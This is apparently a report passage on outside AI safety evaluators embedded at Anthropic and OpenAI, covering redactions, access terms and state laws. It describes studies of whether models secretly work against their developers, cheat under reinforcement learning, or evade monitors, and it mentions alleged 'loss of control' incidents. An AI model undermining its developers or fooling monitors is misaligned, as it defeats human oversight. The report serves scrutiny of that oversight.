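Readers can follow the growth in benchmark scores, including those of the unreleased models, but not METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion and said its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the work. Readers would need the redacted pages to judge how weak the conclusion is.

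METR acknowledged that its study was not transparent about the evidence and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the data. Outside experts had no chance to interpret it and might have reached different conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing what was driving the speedup could show other developers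 how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying.

The second reason is strong for a description of a particular training method but weaker for summary figures, such as the share of the speedup that came from each stage of training, because a rival would learn less from them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted text was of each kind. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which complicates its motives. Evidence of fast progress embarrasses a company whose chief executive has called for a slowdown, but it may please investors.

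McCandlish described the study as separate from the embedded evaluators' work, since Anthropic and METR had started it earlier in the year. Its terms differed from those of the October agreement, which lets Anthropic redact only predefined categories. The heavy redactions in November therefore do not show how Anthropic will use that narrower power, though they do show how much of the useful evidence it considers too sensitive to publish. If the predefined categories include anything that might help a competitor, a later report could be redacted just as heavily.

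McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. They focus on models during training and internal use, the period that Apollo says final tests miss. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that each would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with responsible staff.

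| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with approved staff contacts |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitors | One training run at first, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after training | Approved models, documents and researchers |
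| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, which can teach it to cheat. METR will be able to query checkpoints from the chosen run, read records of the model's attempts and examine what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The first phase would not cover a problem in a smaller run. METR's October proposal suggested that evaluators running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment would be "less expansive".

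Goodfire's role is the least like an evaluator's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, publishing some of what it learns as the work proceeds. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined the offer. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is likely to be a weaker check on the company than an evaluator's work.

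### Apollo's terms

Apollo disclosed its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three, describing its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. If all six people work full time from mid-November, they will put in a combined total of about 500 working days by mid-March 2027. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 working days between them on OpenAI's premises. Four months is more than four times the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice,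 so a short testing window is no longer the main limit.

The first claim is the hardest to judge without internal records, because an outsider cannot see whether a training task rewarded deception. The developer may not know either. For this stage, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. Because Apollo receives only selected models and checkpoints, it could miss a problem that lies elsewhere. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

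Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the monitor's logs or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

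The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee's recollection may be wrong and publishing a remark could expose the person who made it. But it makes it harder to publish facts that nobody wrote down, such as pressure from a manager or a warning that a team ignored. Apollo will often have no record that could establish these, so it will need OpenAI to confirm something unflattering. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI more reason not to stay silent.

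OpenAI also approves which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule could deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Suppose 100 employees worked on a training run and five know about a problem. An evaluator who interviews ten chosen at random has about a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the company draws up the list and leaves those five out, even by accident, the chance is zero.

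### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics immediately said that the November agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked.

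Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can approve individual members of some research teams and that time and access vary by evaluator. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI justified the agreements by citing the White House accord without mentioning Altman's promise, and he feared that the company was retreating from that promise.

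OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing key safety claims.

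Ahmad's reply is about how sensitive the material is, while the critics object to who chooses it, so both may be right. Anthropic's terms with METR show that a company can offer more.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Length | Not given | Four months |
| Talking to employees | Employees may share information as with a colleague, apart from three excluded categories | Approved employees, and others once OpenAI knows |
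| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Commenting on redactions | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

OpenAI's lack of standards explains why its first agreements might need revising, but not why they are narrower than what Altman promised, since there were no standards when he made the promise either. However, OpenAI has called this the first phase, and a pilot can reasonably start small. Later in November, OpenAI also released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time. thezvi called this an excellent sign.

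### What the companies must do by law

US law did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to let these evaluators in. In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". States have gone further, as Kalkar and colleagues describe, but most of their laws concern the evaluators and do not require developers to work with them.

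| Measure | What it does | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Records a pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | None in law |
| California SB 813 | Lets organisations earn state recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods | None |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires independent audits of catastrophic risk every year from 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers |

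Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state can choose up to five expert groups to test AI systems against its own standards, and Virginia has asked a state commission whether such groups would be useful. Ohio is considering a voluntary licence. In Congress, a discussion draft from June would have the US centre at NIST license evaluators.

Illinois therefore has the only one of these state laws that requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit, and a yearly audit may be slow for this industry. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version examined, and that evaluators should reassess a model when its developer updates it. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An annual audit could still test whether a company's methods for assessing catastrophic risk are sound, since those methods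 change less often than its models.

A court can also force a company to hand over evidence, which no embedded evaluator can do. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Wijk and colleagues had spent six days at OpenAI, at its invitation, investigating one of those incidents.
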